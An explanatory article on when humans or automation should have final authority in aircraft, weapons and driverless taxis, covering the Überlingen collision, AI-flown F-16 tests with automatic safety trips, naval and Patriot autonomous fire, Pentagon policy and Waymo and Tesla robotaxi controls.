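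On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo Boeing with a crew of two were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The only controller on duty for that airspace noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued an advisory to climb to the Tupolev and an advisory to descend to the Boeing. The Boeing's crew followed theirs. The Tupolev's crew briefly discussed the contradiction and continued to follow the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS had advised. Both aircraft descended, and 36 seconds after the first resolution advisories they collided at just under 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

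Both aircraft would probably have survived if their crews had followed the same rule. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. If both had obeyed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,000 feet beneath it. The controller was at a disadvantage because he had older information and was also handling another aircraft on a different frequency, not because he was less intelligent than the software.

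The Tupolev's crew had some reason to be confused, because the documents available to them disagreed about which instruction took priority. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision between two Japanese airliners the year before. After Überlingen, the international rules explicitly required pilots to follow a resolution advisory even when a controller told them to do the opposite. This supports letting the machine prevail, but only for the few seconds of an advisory, and a pilot may still depart from the advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft. Once the danger of collision has passed, the controller is in charge again.

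### Katy, Texas

On the road, the person can usually override the system by pressing a pedal. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving engaged was driving down a residential street in Katy, a suburb of Houston. The street ends at a junction where drivers must turn right. The car went straight on, entered a driveway and crashed into a house, killing a person inside.

According to the NTSB's preliminary report *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data from the car show that the driver overrode the software by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was doing more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

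Fortune (2026) reports that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on, and describes the finding as a sign that the software was not to blame. The driver's statement and the finding can both be true, because the system was engaged but his foot had overridden its control of the speed. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause and says that all aspects remain under investigation.

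The preliminary report doesn't explain why the driver pressed the pedal. A driver may floor the accelerator on purpose, mistake it for the brake, or pass out with a foot on it, and the pedal sensor can't distinguish these cases.

The car's surroundings could help to distinguish a deliberate press of the accelerator from a mistaken one. Full acceleration makes sense on a motorway slip road or to get off a level crossing, but drivers almost never need to do 70 mph on a street that ends at a row of houses. A car with map and speed-limit data could block that speed there while still obeying the brake, much as Auto GCAS ignores sideways movements of the stick but lets the pilot cancel the recovery. Whether such a limit would have saved the person in Katy depends on when the driver pressed the pedal, how fast the car was then going and what the software would have done next.

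### When an override reduces harm

A small calculation can show when people are safer with an override than without one. Consider a single trip, and let

- *p* be the chance of a dangerous machine error,
- *d* the chance that the person catches such an error in time,
- *f* the chance that the person overrides by mistake when the machine is working properly,
- *h* the chance that a mistaken override causes harm.

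Assume that every dangerous error causes harm unless the person catches it, and that all harms are equally bad. Without an override, the chance of harm is *p*. With one, it is

*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*fh*.

The first term covers the errors that the person misses, and the second covers the harm that the person causes. The override makes the trip safer when this sum is smaller than *p*, which simplifies to

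*p·d* > (1 − *p*)·*f·h*.

In other words, the rescues must outnumber the harmful mistakes. As a hypothetical example, suppose the person catches 30% of the machine's errors (*d* = 0.3), overrides it by mistake once in 100,000 trips (*f* = 0.00001), and causes harm in a tenth of those mistaken overrides (*h* = 0.1).

| Per million trips | *p* = 0.0001 | *p* = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous machine errors | 100 | 1 |
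| Harms the person prevents | 30 | 0.3 |
| Harms the person causes | About 1 | About 1 |
| Effect of the override | 29 fewer harms | 0.7 more harms |

If the machine improves a hundredfold with no other change, a person with an override goes from being a great help to being a slight danger. The override stops making trips safer on balance when the machine's rate of dangerous errors, *p*, falls to about *fh*/*d*, or roughly one in 300,000 trips.

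As the machine improves, the human override may start doing more harm than good sooner, because people watch a reliable machine less closely. If the machine makes one error in 100,000 trips, a person who catches 30% of its errors still does more good than harm. If that person relaxes and catches only 5%, the override prevents 0.5 harms per million trips and causes about one.

Instead of removing the override, designers can make mistaken overrides less harmful. If a mistaken override leads only to a gentle stop, and *h* falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the override is worth having even at one error in a million trips. The accelerator and the brake therefore need separate calculations. Braking by mistake can cause a rear-end crash, but on a quiet residential street it is usually harmless, unlike flooring the accelerator.

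The formula also applies when a machine overrides a person. Auto GCAS does well because it catches a large share of otherwise fatal dives and hardly ever acts when the pilot is fine. The original MCAS did badly because a single broken sensor could set it off and a false activation was hard to survive. Automatic limits on experimental flight software apply the same reasoning to one machine overruling another.

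### What the formula leaves out

Engineers rarely know any of the four rates. If a system completes *n* trips without a dangerous error, its true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. Showing that *p* is below one in a million would therefore take about three million faultless trips, and a major software update could make the old trips poor evidence. Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic pull-ups in testing without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, but on that evidence alone it could still fail as often as once in about 560. The rate of mistaken overrides is even harder to measure, because someone has to work out what the machine would have done.

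An average error rate also doesn't show where the errors happen. Suppose *p* is one in a million overall, so that the override seems to do more harm than good, but 90% of the errors occur in the 1% of trips that involve thick fog. The chance of an error in fog is then 0.00009, and in every million foggy trips the override prevents 27 harms and causes one. People see badly in fog too, but they would need to catch only about one error in 90 to break even. They might also override by mistake more often in fog, which would raise that threshold. On clear days, the same override does more harm than good. This difference is the best argument for letting authority depend on the situation, though that only works if the car or the driver recognises the fog in time.

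Some dangers fall outside *p*. A test fleet can measure how often software misjudges a bend, but not how often somebody will hack it and redirect the car. An attacker can choose the moment and may target thousands of cars at once. The software may also work perfectly towards the wrong goal, such as reaching an address the person aboard never asked for. Past reliability is a poor guide to these risks, so a way to stop the vehicle is worth having even when ordinary errors are extremely rare.

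But the person can also have the wrong goal. In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately set the autopilot to descend into the Alps. The aircraft followed his commands, and all 150 people aboard were killed. A ground-avoidance system that he couldn't disable might have prevented the crash, but if a sensor froze, the same system could cause a crash that the crew was trying to prevent. For cars, an override that can only bring the vehicle to a safe stop reduces this conflict, because a confused or malicious driver can't do much damage with it. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so a person or a machine must keep control of it.

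## What does the crew do when software flies the fighter or fires the ship's guns?

Armed forces have a stronger reason than carmakers to let software act before a person can check it, because an enemy may shoot first. They have still kept people aboard fighters flown by experimental software and ships whose guns can fire automatically.

### From a simulator to a real F-16

The best-known crewed tests come from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. ACE uses dogfights, which are close-range fights between aircraft, to study whether pilots can trust software with fast manoeuvres. In August 2020 DARPA held a simulated tournament between programs from eight teams. The winner, written by the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 instructor 5–0 while he flew with a virtual-reality headset.

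That score exaggerated what the software could have done in a real aircraft. The simulator gave the software the opponent's exact position at every moment, which real sensors can't do. The software also made many of its gun attacks head-on. Air Force training rules forbid these because the aircraft might collide, so the instructor presumably had little practice against them.

DARPA and the Air Force then moved to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School had long used to imitate the handling of other aircraft. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, AI agents (programs that choose the manoeuvres themselves) flew it on 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* reports that four companies supplied software for ACE. Some agents practised dogfighting and others combat beyond visual range, where pilots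 rely on long-range missiles. All their opponents were simulated, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026).

In September 2023, the X-62A fought a real opponent, a crewed F-16, in a series of trials over a couple of weeks. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other during these attacks, so the reported 1,200 miles per hour may well have been their closing speed, with each jet flying at about 600.

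The U.S. Air Force's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* records that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the front seat of an AI-piloted F-16 on 2 May 2024. The software fought a human-flown jet and pulled up to 5 g. Kendall was a passenger, while a safety pilot in the back seat supervised. Neither touched the controls during the hour-long flight, according to the Air Force account in Task & Purpose's *An AI-piloted F-16 flew the Air Force’s top leader in a dogfight*.

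### What the clean record covers

Officials have not disclosed who won the 2023 dogfights. At a briefing reported in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, they cited national security and said only that the agents had "performed well in general". Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who ran ACE for DARPA, said that asking who won missed much of what the team had tested. That is a fair point about flight safety, the main purpose of the tests. But without the score, rules and starting positions, nobody outside the programme can judge whether the software fights better than a pilot.

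The Air Force's statement that the safety pilots never had to step in covers only the dogfights. Kohler does not extend it to all 21 test flights in the programme, and the statement does not cover any occasions when the aircraft disengaged the software automatically.

The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, an average of nearly 4,800 per flight, and sometimes had a new version ready within a day. The flights were therefore not repeated trials of one system. Even if the software had stayed the same and every flight had gone perfectly, the rule of thumb used earlier would allow a true failure rate as high as one flight in seven (3/21). The flights show that a team can test fast-changing software in a real fighter without losing the aircraft, but they are weak evidence of how often any one version would fail.

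### Limits that act before the pilot

The X-62A's main protection was its system of automatic "safety trips", rather than the safety pilots' reflexes. Engineers first proved the trips in the late 1990s, and they monitor more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news service The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the trip disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and only then gives control to the safety pilot.

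An example with invented numbers shows why the limits have to work without the pilot. Suppose the software pulls so hard that the load on the aircraft rises by 6 g per second. If the limits trip at 7 g and take a tenth of a second to work, the load stops rising at 7.6 g. A safety pilot who noticed at 7 g and needed 0.87 seconds to react, the average for drivers braking at a red stop sign, would let the load reach 12.2 g, which is above the F-16's design limit of 9 g.

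Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, served as one of ACE's safety pilots. He told The Air Current that after a trip "you have to almost take a breath for a second", because the aircraft still seems to be in trouble before it slowly recovers. He found this disconcerting but said the trips protect the aircraft very well. The safety pilot thus has to trust the trip system while recovering from the software's errors, and the right first response may be to do nothing. Gray rated every flight as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary flying in an F-16.

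The team upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 to run learned software but left the trips unchanged, which Gray considered hugely important. The trips only compare measurements with fixed bounds, so they work regardless of how an agent chose a manoeuvre. Engineers can therefore test the trips thoroughly once and rewrite the agent every day.

The X-62A also deals with the immediate danger before the handover, so the pilot takes over an aircraft that is already recovering. This order is better than that in a Level 3 car, where the driver may have to take over while a problem is getting worse.

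But limits of this kind can only catch errors that show up in the measurements. An agent can stay within every bound on speed, load and attitude while it chases the wrong aircraft. Tripping a limit during a test loses only some data, but a fighter that stops manoeuvring for several seconds in combat may give the enemy an easy shot. An air force that wanted to use learned software in combat would have to decide which limits should still interrupt it. There was also no established way to certify such software for flight when Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, spoke to Breaking Defense and other reporters about the dogfights.

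### Missiles, radar and a live target

Later tests have come closer to real combat. In May and June 2025, a Swedish Gripen E fighter made three flights over the Baltic with Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing. By the last flight, on 3 June, Centaur was fighting a crewed Gripen D beyond visual range, according to The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. Airframer's *Centaur AI guides Gripen E through autonomous Baltic combat* (2025) notes that a safety pilot was on standby. The Gripen E has one seat, so one person had to watch the software, be ready to fly and respond to its advice about weapons.

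Accounts differ on what that advice was. Saab (2025), which makes the aircraft, announced that Centaur "cued the pilot to fire". Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reports that it "issued fire commands". The difference would matter a great deal with live missiles, because a pilot who receives a cue still decides whether to shoot, whereas a command could mean that the software decides. Saab's wording is safer to rely on, since the company flew the tests and Breaking Defense also describes a cue.

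In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that its software had flown the X-62A through missile-evasion manoeuvres. Test Pilot School students helped to define the scenario and train the agent, which practised in billions of simulated missions. Engineers could correct the code and return it to the aircraft within hours. The Aviationist reports more than 100 test points (single planned manoeuvres or conditions, not flights). It also confirms that test pilots were aboard to disengage the agent if necessary. AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) reports that the missile was simulated. The pilots and aircraft underwent real acceleration, but the software did not have to find a real missile with imperfect sensors.

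A test announced in August removed part of that shortcut. An infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a real T-38 jet and passed the data to an agent, which steered the X-62A into position to intercept the T-38. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the agent completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. The company doesn't disclose how many attempts failed, whether the T-38 tried to get away or who was aboard the X-62A. The result is good evidence that an agent can fly on live sensor data, but only weak evidence of how it would do against a pilot trying to deceive the sensor.

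### The pilot as mission commander

None of these tests aims simply to replace the person in the cockpit. In ACE's original concept, the pilot becomes a mission commander who sets goals and limits and authorises firing, while software manoeuvres the aircraft. The commander might also direct several uncrewed aircraft. Lockheed Martin argues that pilots who delegate complex tasks can concentrate on tactical information. Valpiani expects such software to augment people without necessarily replacing them, and gives automatic ground collision avoidance as an example.

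This division of labour is meant to take the pilot out of the fastest control loop, where people perform worst, and leave them the decisions that can wait for seconds or minutes. In combat, however, the fast decisions can't always be separated from the slower ones.

Software that turns a fighter without warning can leave its human commander unconscious. Pilots who pull the stick themselves know the acceleration is coming and tense their muscles against it, but when software makes the turn, they may be looking down at a map. A pilot who passes out from acceleration is typically unconscious for about 12 seconds and then confused for about as long. At 250 metres per second, the aircraft travels about six kilometres in those 24 seconds.

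The software could turn more gently to protect its passenger, but this has a price. In a level turn at speed *v* and load factor *n* (the load in g), an aircraft changes direction at a rate of

*ω* = *g*√(*n*² − 1)/*v*,

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. At 250 metres per second, a 9-g turn covers about 20 degrees a second and reverses the aircraft's direction in 9 seconds. A 5-g turn takes more than 16. Against a missile, the gentler turn may kill the pilot it was meant to protect.

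The software also needs to detect that the commander has passed out. In an ordinary fighter, a slack hand on the stick is a clue, but a mission commander isn't supposed to be holding the stick. Designers would need another way to tell, such as a regular prompt or a sensor in the helmet. They would also have to separate permission to defend the aircraft from permission to attack, which a conscious commander gives together. The software should keep dodging missiles while the commander is unconscious, but it shouldn't start an attack based on an order that the commander can no longer withdraw.

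**A formation under mixed control.** Suppose people fly two of the four aircraft in a fight and software agents fly the other two. Four of the six pairs that could collide then have a person in one aircraft and an agent in the other. Human wingmen can anticipate one another because they have trained together, but an agent that has learned its own tactics may turn in a way nobody expects. The collision at Überlingen happened because two crews followed different instructions, and a mixed formation needs a common rule even more than those crews did.

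The commander can set part of that rule in advance, for example by giving each aircraft its own band of altitude. This works until one of them has to dive to avoid a missile. From then on, the agents must avoid the crewed aircraft without waiting for instructions, and their human wingmen must know how the agents will do it. The X-62A's dogfights in 2023 didn't test any of this, because it flew against only a single opponent. Hefron told Breaking Defense that a fight with a human and an AI pilot on the same side was a milestone still to come.

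The commander's attention also limits how many uncrewed aircraft they can direct. Suppose each aircraft needs one decision a minute, and each decision takes ten seconds. Four aircraft take up 40 seconds of every minute. Six take up all of it, leaving no time to follow what the commander's own jet is doing. In practice the requests would arrive in bunches, during the most dangerous moments, so the commander would fall behind well before the sixth aircraft.

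If an enemy aircraft is in the gunsight for only one second, the commander can't notice it, identify it, decide whether to fire and approve the shot in that time. The software can take the shot only if it already has permission.

A pilot can give permission in advance and still choose the target, by picking out one enemy aircraft and leaving the software to decide when to fire. US policy classes a weapon used this way as semi-autonomous, because a person has selected the target. But the pilot's information gets older the longer the software waits to fire. If the chosen aircraft passes close to a friendly one, the software may confuse the two and track the friendly one. The pilot would have to notice the switch and cancel the permission, which brings back the problem of a silent failure. A permission that expires after a few seconds reduces this risk, but the pilot then has to renew it in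 the middle of a fight.

Long-range missiles fit the commander's role better. The chance to launch at a target tens of kilometres away usually lasts much longer than a second, so a pilot has time to respond to a cue like Centaur's. Whether the pilot really decides depends on what the display shows. A pilot who sees only that the software recommends firing is in a similar position to Bainbridge's operator, who had to check a computer's decisions without being able to repeat its reasoning.

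### Guns that can fire by themselves

Decades ago, navies already faced the problem of having only a second to fire. The US Navy has used the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, as a last defence against missiles since 1980. In automatic mode it searches for targets, assesses from their movement whether they threaten the ship, fires without anyone pressing a trigger, and corrects its aim by tracking its own shells.

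The geometry explains why. A missile that skims the waves stays below the horizon until it is fairly close. Radar can see it at a distance of roughly

*d* ≈ 4.1(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres,

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, this gives about 27.5 kilometres. The table assumes that the gun is effective within 1.5 kilometres.

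| Missile speed | From the horizon to the ship | From the gun's effective range to the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s (just below the speed of sound) | 92 s | 5 s |
| 700 m/s (about twice the speed of sound) | 39 s | 2.1 s |
| 1,000 m/s (about three times the speed of sound) | 28 s | 1.5 s |

In 92 seconds, a well-trained crew can do a good deal against a single slow missile, including firing the ship's longer-range weapons. If eight such missiles appear at once, the crew has 11.5 seconds for each. By the time a missile is within the gun's range, a person could at most stop the gun from firing, and even that would be hard if the missile were fast. In January 2024, according to US officials, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a cruise missile from Yemen that had come within about a mile. At 300 metres per second, the missile would have hit the ship in little more than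 five seconds.

The crew's main decisions, made earlier, are when to put the gun in automatic mode, which directions it may cover and when to switch it off. Those choices can go wrong too. In a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 that was towing a practice target for it. Both airmen ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the A-6 was out of range.

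Leaving the decision to fire to a person doesn't guarantee better results. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The captain, not the software, decided to fire. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. They made this mistake even though they had about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch, far longer than the timing condition requires.

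### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The think tank CSIS made the same point about the 2012 version in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. CSIS also noted that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in the department's policy.

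The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may track them and time the shot. The operator may select a specific group, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, but not a category as broad as "any aircraft of this model". Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action. It is also "operator-supervised" if its design lets operators stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A Phalanx in automatic mode with a crew member at the console fits the operator-supervised category.

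Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied installations or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, so a ship's gun may engage an incoming missile under it, but a system that selects people as targets does not qualify. Exempt weapons still have to pass the ordinary tests and legal reviews.

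The exemption makes sense because the situation is so restricted. The weapon protects people who would otherwise probably die, fires at machines, and engages them close to its own ship. But the definition of "supervised" requires a design that lets an operator stop an engagement in time, and no operator can do that in the last two seconds of a missile's flight. An operator can still prevent a long series of errors, for example by switching the gun off after it fires once at the wrong target.

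The directive also helps explain why the X-62A and the Phalanx fall under different rules. It does not cover unarmed vehicles, however autonomous, so software that only flies a test aircraft is a matter for flight-safety engineers. If the same aircraft carried live missiles and the software chose the targets, the senior review would apply unless the weapon fit one of the exemptions.

These rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June 2026, so the update was due by 3 September. That week, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI mandate* still treated the update as pending. The 2023 wording is therefore the right starting point, but a new version could change what the exemption covers. Just Security's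 *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

A separate change suggests that people will supervise more and approve less. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its unpublished doctrine on choosing targets, which now describes possible future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's account of the document, along with a Pentagon official's reply that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing present practice, so the reply and the doctrine can both be accurate. If such systems are adopted, many more people will have the job of a Phalanx operator, in situations much less restricted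 than the defence of one ship.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The clearest record of how that job can fail comes from the Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its crews sat in a control cabin and weren't aboard a vehicle in the way a ship's crew is, but their task was much the same. They supervised software that classified fast-approaching objects and could fire at them automatically.

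On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft didn't answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, which could have shown the crew more of the air traffic. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that their training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than spotting false alarms.

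On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to later accounts, commanders ordered launchers made ready in case they had to fire, but one battery's software was set to fire automatically, so readying its launcher started the engagement without anyone deciding to fire.

In both cases the crew had more time than a driver gets beside a lorry, and a person had the authority to stop the launch, but the crews lacked a good reason to doubt the screen. A Pentagon advisory board later noted that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That habit would have helped them under a heavy missile attack, but it served them badly when most of the objects in the sky were friendly.

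The Tornado case also shows a weakness in any rule that allows automatic fire only at equipment. The software classified the aircraft as a missile, which would have been a permissible target, and fired on it with two people inside. Such a rule protects people only as well as the software can tell an aircraft from a missile.

The traffic over Iraq made such mistakes likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot crews faced nine ballistic missiles. If the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in 10,000 sorties, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. A crew that approved every alarm would usually be right but would still kill pilots on its own side.

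A ship alone on the open sea, with no friendly aircraft nearby and an attack expected, has much better odds that its target is hostile than a Patriot battery under a busy air route, but it loses that advantage near an aircraft carrier or an airport. The captain can't judge each incoming object in the last few seconds, but usually has minutes or hours beforehand to decide whether the surroundings are safe enough to let the guns fire by themselves.

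## What can a passenger control in a vehicle without a driver?

Someone who hails a driverless taxi can choose where it goes, ask it to stop and call for help. They don't have the kind of say in how the car drives that a ship's captain has in deciding when the guns may fire automatically. The law generally doesn't hold the passenger responsible for the driving.

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. It operates in 15 cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The cars are Level 4, so nobody aboard ever has to take over the driving.

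### What the buttons do

The only controls Waymo's passengers may use are the screens, seat adjustment and windows, according to *In-car features*, a Waymo help page for riders. If a passenger touches the steering wheel or sits behind it, the ride stops, according to PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber*.

| What the passenger wants | What they can do | The catch |
|---|---|---|
| To go somewhere else | Change the destination or add a stop in the app | The software picks the route |
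| To stop early | Tap "Pull over" in the app or on the screen | The car looks for a safe spot first |
| To talk to someone | Tap "Support" on the screen or call from the app | The person who answers can't drive the car |
| To call the police | Dial 911, directly or through the app | The car may stay where it is until they arrive |
| To get out | Pull the inside door handle | If it fails, Support has to unlock the door remotely |

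Passengers therefore keep only the strategic kind of effort among the three involved in driving, and the company can overrule them even there. Waymo once ended a couple's ride early because its operations team had heard about a planned protest, and Support told the couple to find another cab. Benzinga's *Waymo's Solution After Cutting A Ride Short?* reports that they got a refund but had to walk back to their hotel, even though the wife had difficulty walking far.

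Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so even its owner will ride as a passenger. Tesla has begun inviting customers to buy one, with the first deliveries planned for December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

### From the request to the stop

When a passenger taps "Pull over", the car keeps driving while the software looks for a safe place to stop. The passenger can cancel the request in the meantime. Unless the ride is almost over, someone from Support may call to ask whether everything is all right.

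On a freeway, a taxi can take a while to reach a safe place to stop. At 65 mph, it needs 55 seconds to reach an exit one mile away. It could brake gently to a stop in its lane in about 10 seconds, but it would then be stationary in fast traffic. A driver approaching from behind at the same speed, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 8 m/s², needs about 96 metres to stop. If a van between them swerves and reveals the taxi only 60 metres ahead, that driver will hit it unless they can swerve too.

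Sudden braking can also injure people without a collision. TechCrunch obtained records of dozens of workplace injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in one year, including sprains and whiplash. Sudden braking was the most common cause, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

At 25 mph there is much less reason to delay the stop. The driver behind needs only about 25 metres to stop, so a taxi that halts in its lane on a quiet street is mostly a nuisance. Weighing rescues against harmful mistakes, as in the override formula, favours a button that stops the car almost at once on slow streets and sends it to an exit on fast roads. Delay is most dangerous when there is smoke in the cabin or when the passenger has noticed something outside that the software has missed.

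### Who answers when the car needs help

The software can also ask for help itself. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) likens this to phoning a friend. Together with the company's later statements, it describes the following steps:

1. The software meets something ambiguous, such as traffic cones in an odd arrangement, and sends a question. It may do this even if it could carry on without an answer.
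2. A dispatch system assigns the question to a free agent with the right training for that type of request.
3. The agent looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see what happened before.
4. The agent answers, for example by marking which lane the cones close. In the hardest cases, the agent proposes a path.
5. The software compares the answer with what the sensors now show, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
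6. The agent returns to a pool and waits for a question from another car.

The car drives itself throughout, and Waymo says that the software usually settles the question before the agent has replied.

Seven companies described their remote help to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless lorries are designed to pull off the road safely if nobody answers their request for help. Waymo's letter gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines, so sending a question and receiving the answer adds roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The agent also needs time to look and decide, and Waymo says the total averages "a matter of seconds".

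If the total delay is five seconds, a car at 65 mph travels about 145 metres before the answer arrives. Remote agents therefore can't prevent an imminent collision, and Waymo says that isn't their job. Markey also asked about the worst delays and how often the cars request help, but the company gave no figure for either.

About 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Over a week, they worked 11,760 hours for some 400,000 rides, which is less than two minutes per ride even if they were never idle. This is enough for occasional requests, but not if hundreds of cars send them at once. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the streets. The company later said that a surge of requests had delayed some answers.

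Waymo's agents advise on tactical choices, such as which lane to use, and leave the steering and braking to the car. The closest they come to driving is when a car has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can then make it creep out of the lane at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. By February 2026 Waymo had used this only in training. According to its letter, Tesla allows staff to drive a stranded car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

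In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that Waymo's remote agents are human drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. Waymo replies that its software can reject their advice. This protects passengers well if an agent proposes a path through a cyclist the sensors can see, but less well if the agent mistakenly says that an empty, closed road is open, because the sensors may show nothing wrong. In that case, the agent's judgement matters in much the way a driver's would.

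The software can also fail to follow good advice from support staff. In a video posted by Lou Pizzichillo, a pastor in Atlanta, his Waymo stopped sideways across a road, apparently because of chains hanging from a height barrier. A support agent told him that the car was "not taking my suggestion" and that another specialist would have to help. Attack of the Fanboy's *Waymo car gets stuck while trying to leave a parking lot* notes that his posts are the only source for this account.

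Sometimes the quickest help comes from someone at the scene who can drive the vehicle manually. *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (Axios, 2026) reports that a police officer got into a Waymo after a shooting in Austin and drove it out of the way. An officer couldn't do this with a Cybercab because it has no steering wheel.

### An employee in the front seat

When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. The monitor couldn't steer but could stop the car.

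A monitor aboard the car has one great advantage over a remote agent, who waits for the software to request help. Software that has mistaken a closed road for an open one won't send a request, but a monitor who sees the cones can still stop the car, without the delay of a radio link. However, monitors are likely to watch less carefully as the software improves. They also can't swerve, so they can do little about an error that leaves only a second or two to react.

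Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that Tesla was removing the monitors from its robotaxis in Austin. Seven months later, IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026) reported that data from an independent tracking site suggested the whole Austin fleet was running without them. By 19 November, Tesla had robotaxis in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Cybercabs run only in Austin and Dallas, and the other cities have Model Ys. In the San Francisco Bay Area, drivers still supervise the cars because of California's rules.

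Tesla claimed more than a million unsupervised miles by 3 September, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). That is too few to show whether the cars are safe, since human drivers in big cities have only about four police-reportable crashes per million miles. NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab one day after its launch (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*).

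### When the buttons weren't enough

In December 2024, Mike Johns was on his way to an airport in Arizona when his Waymo began to circle a car park. He called support, but the car kept circling for several minutes. Waymo later said a routine software update had fixed the fault. Johns was in little danger and mainly risked missing his flight.

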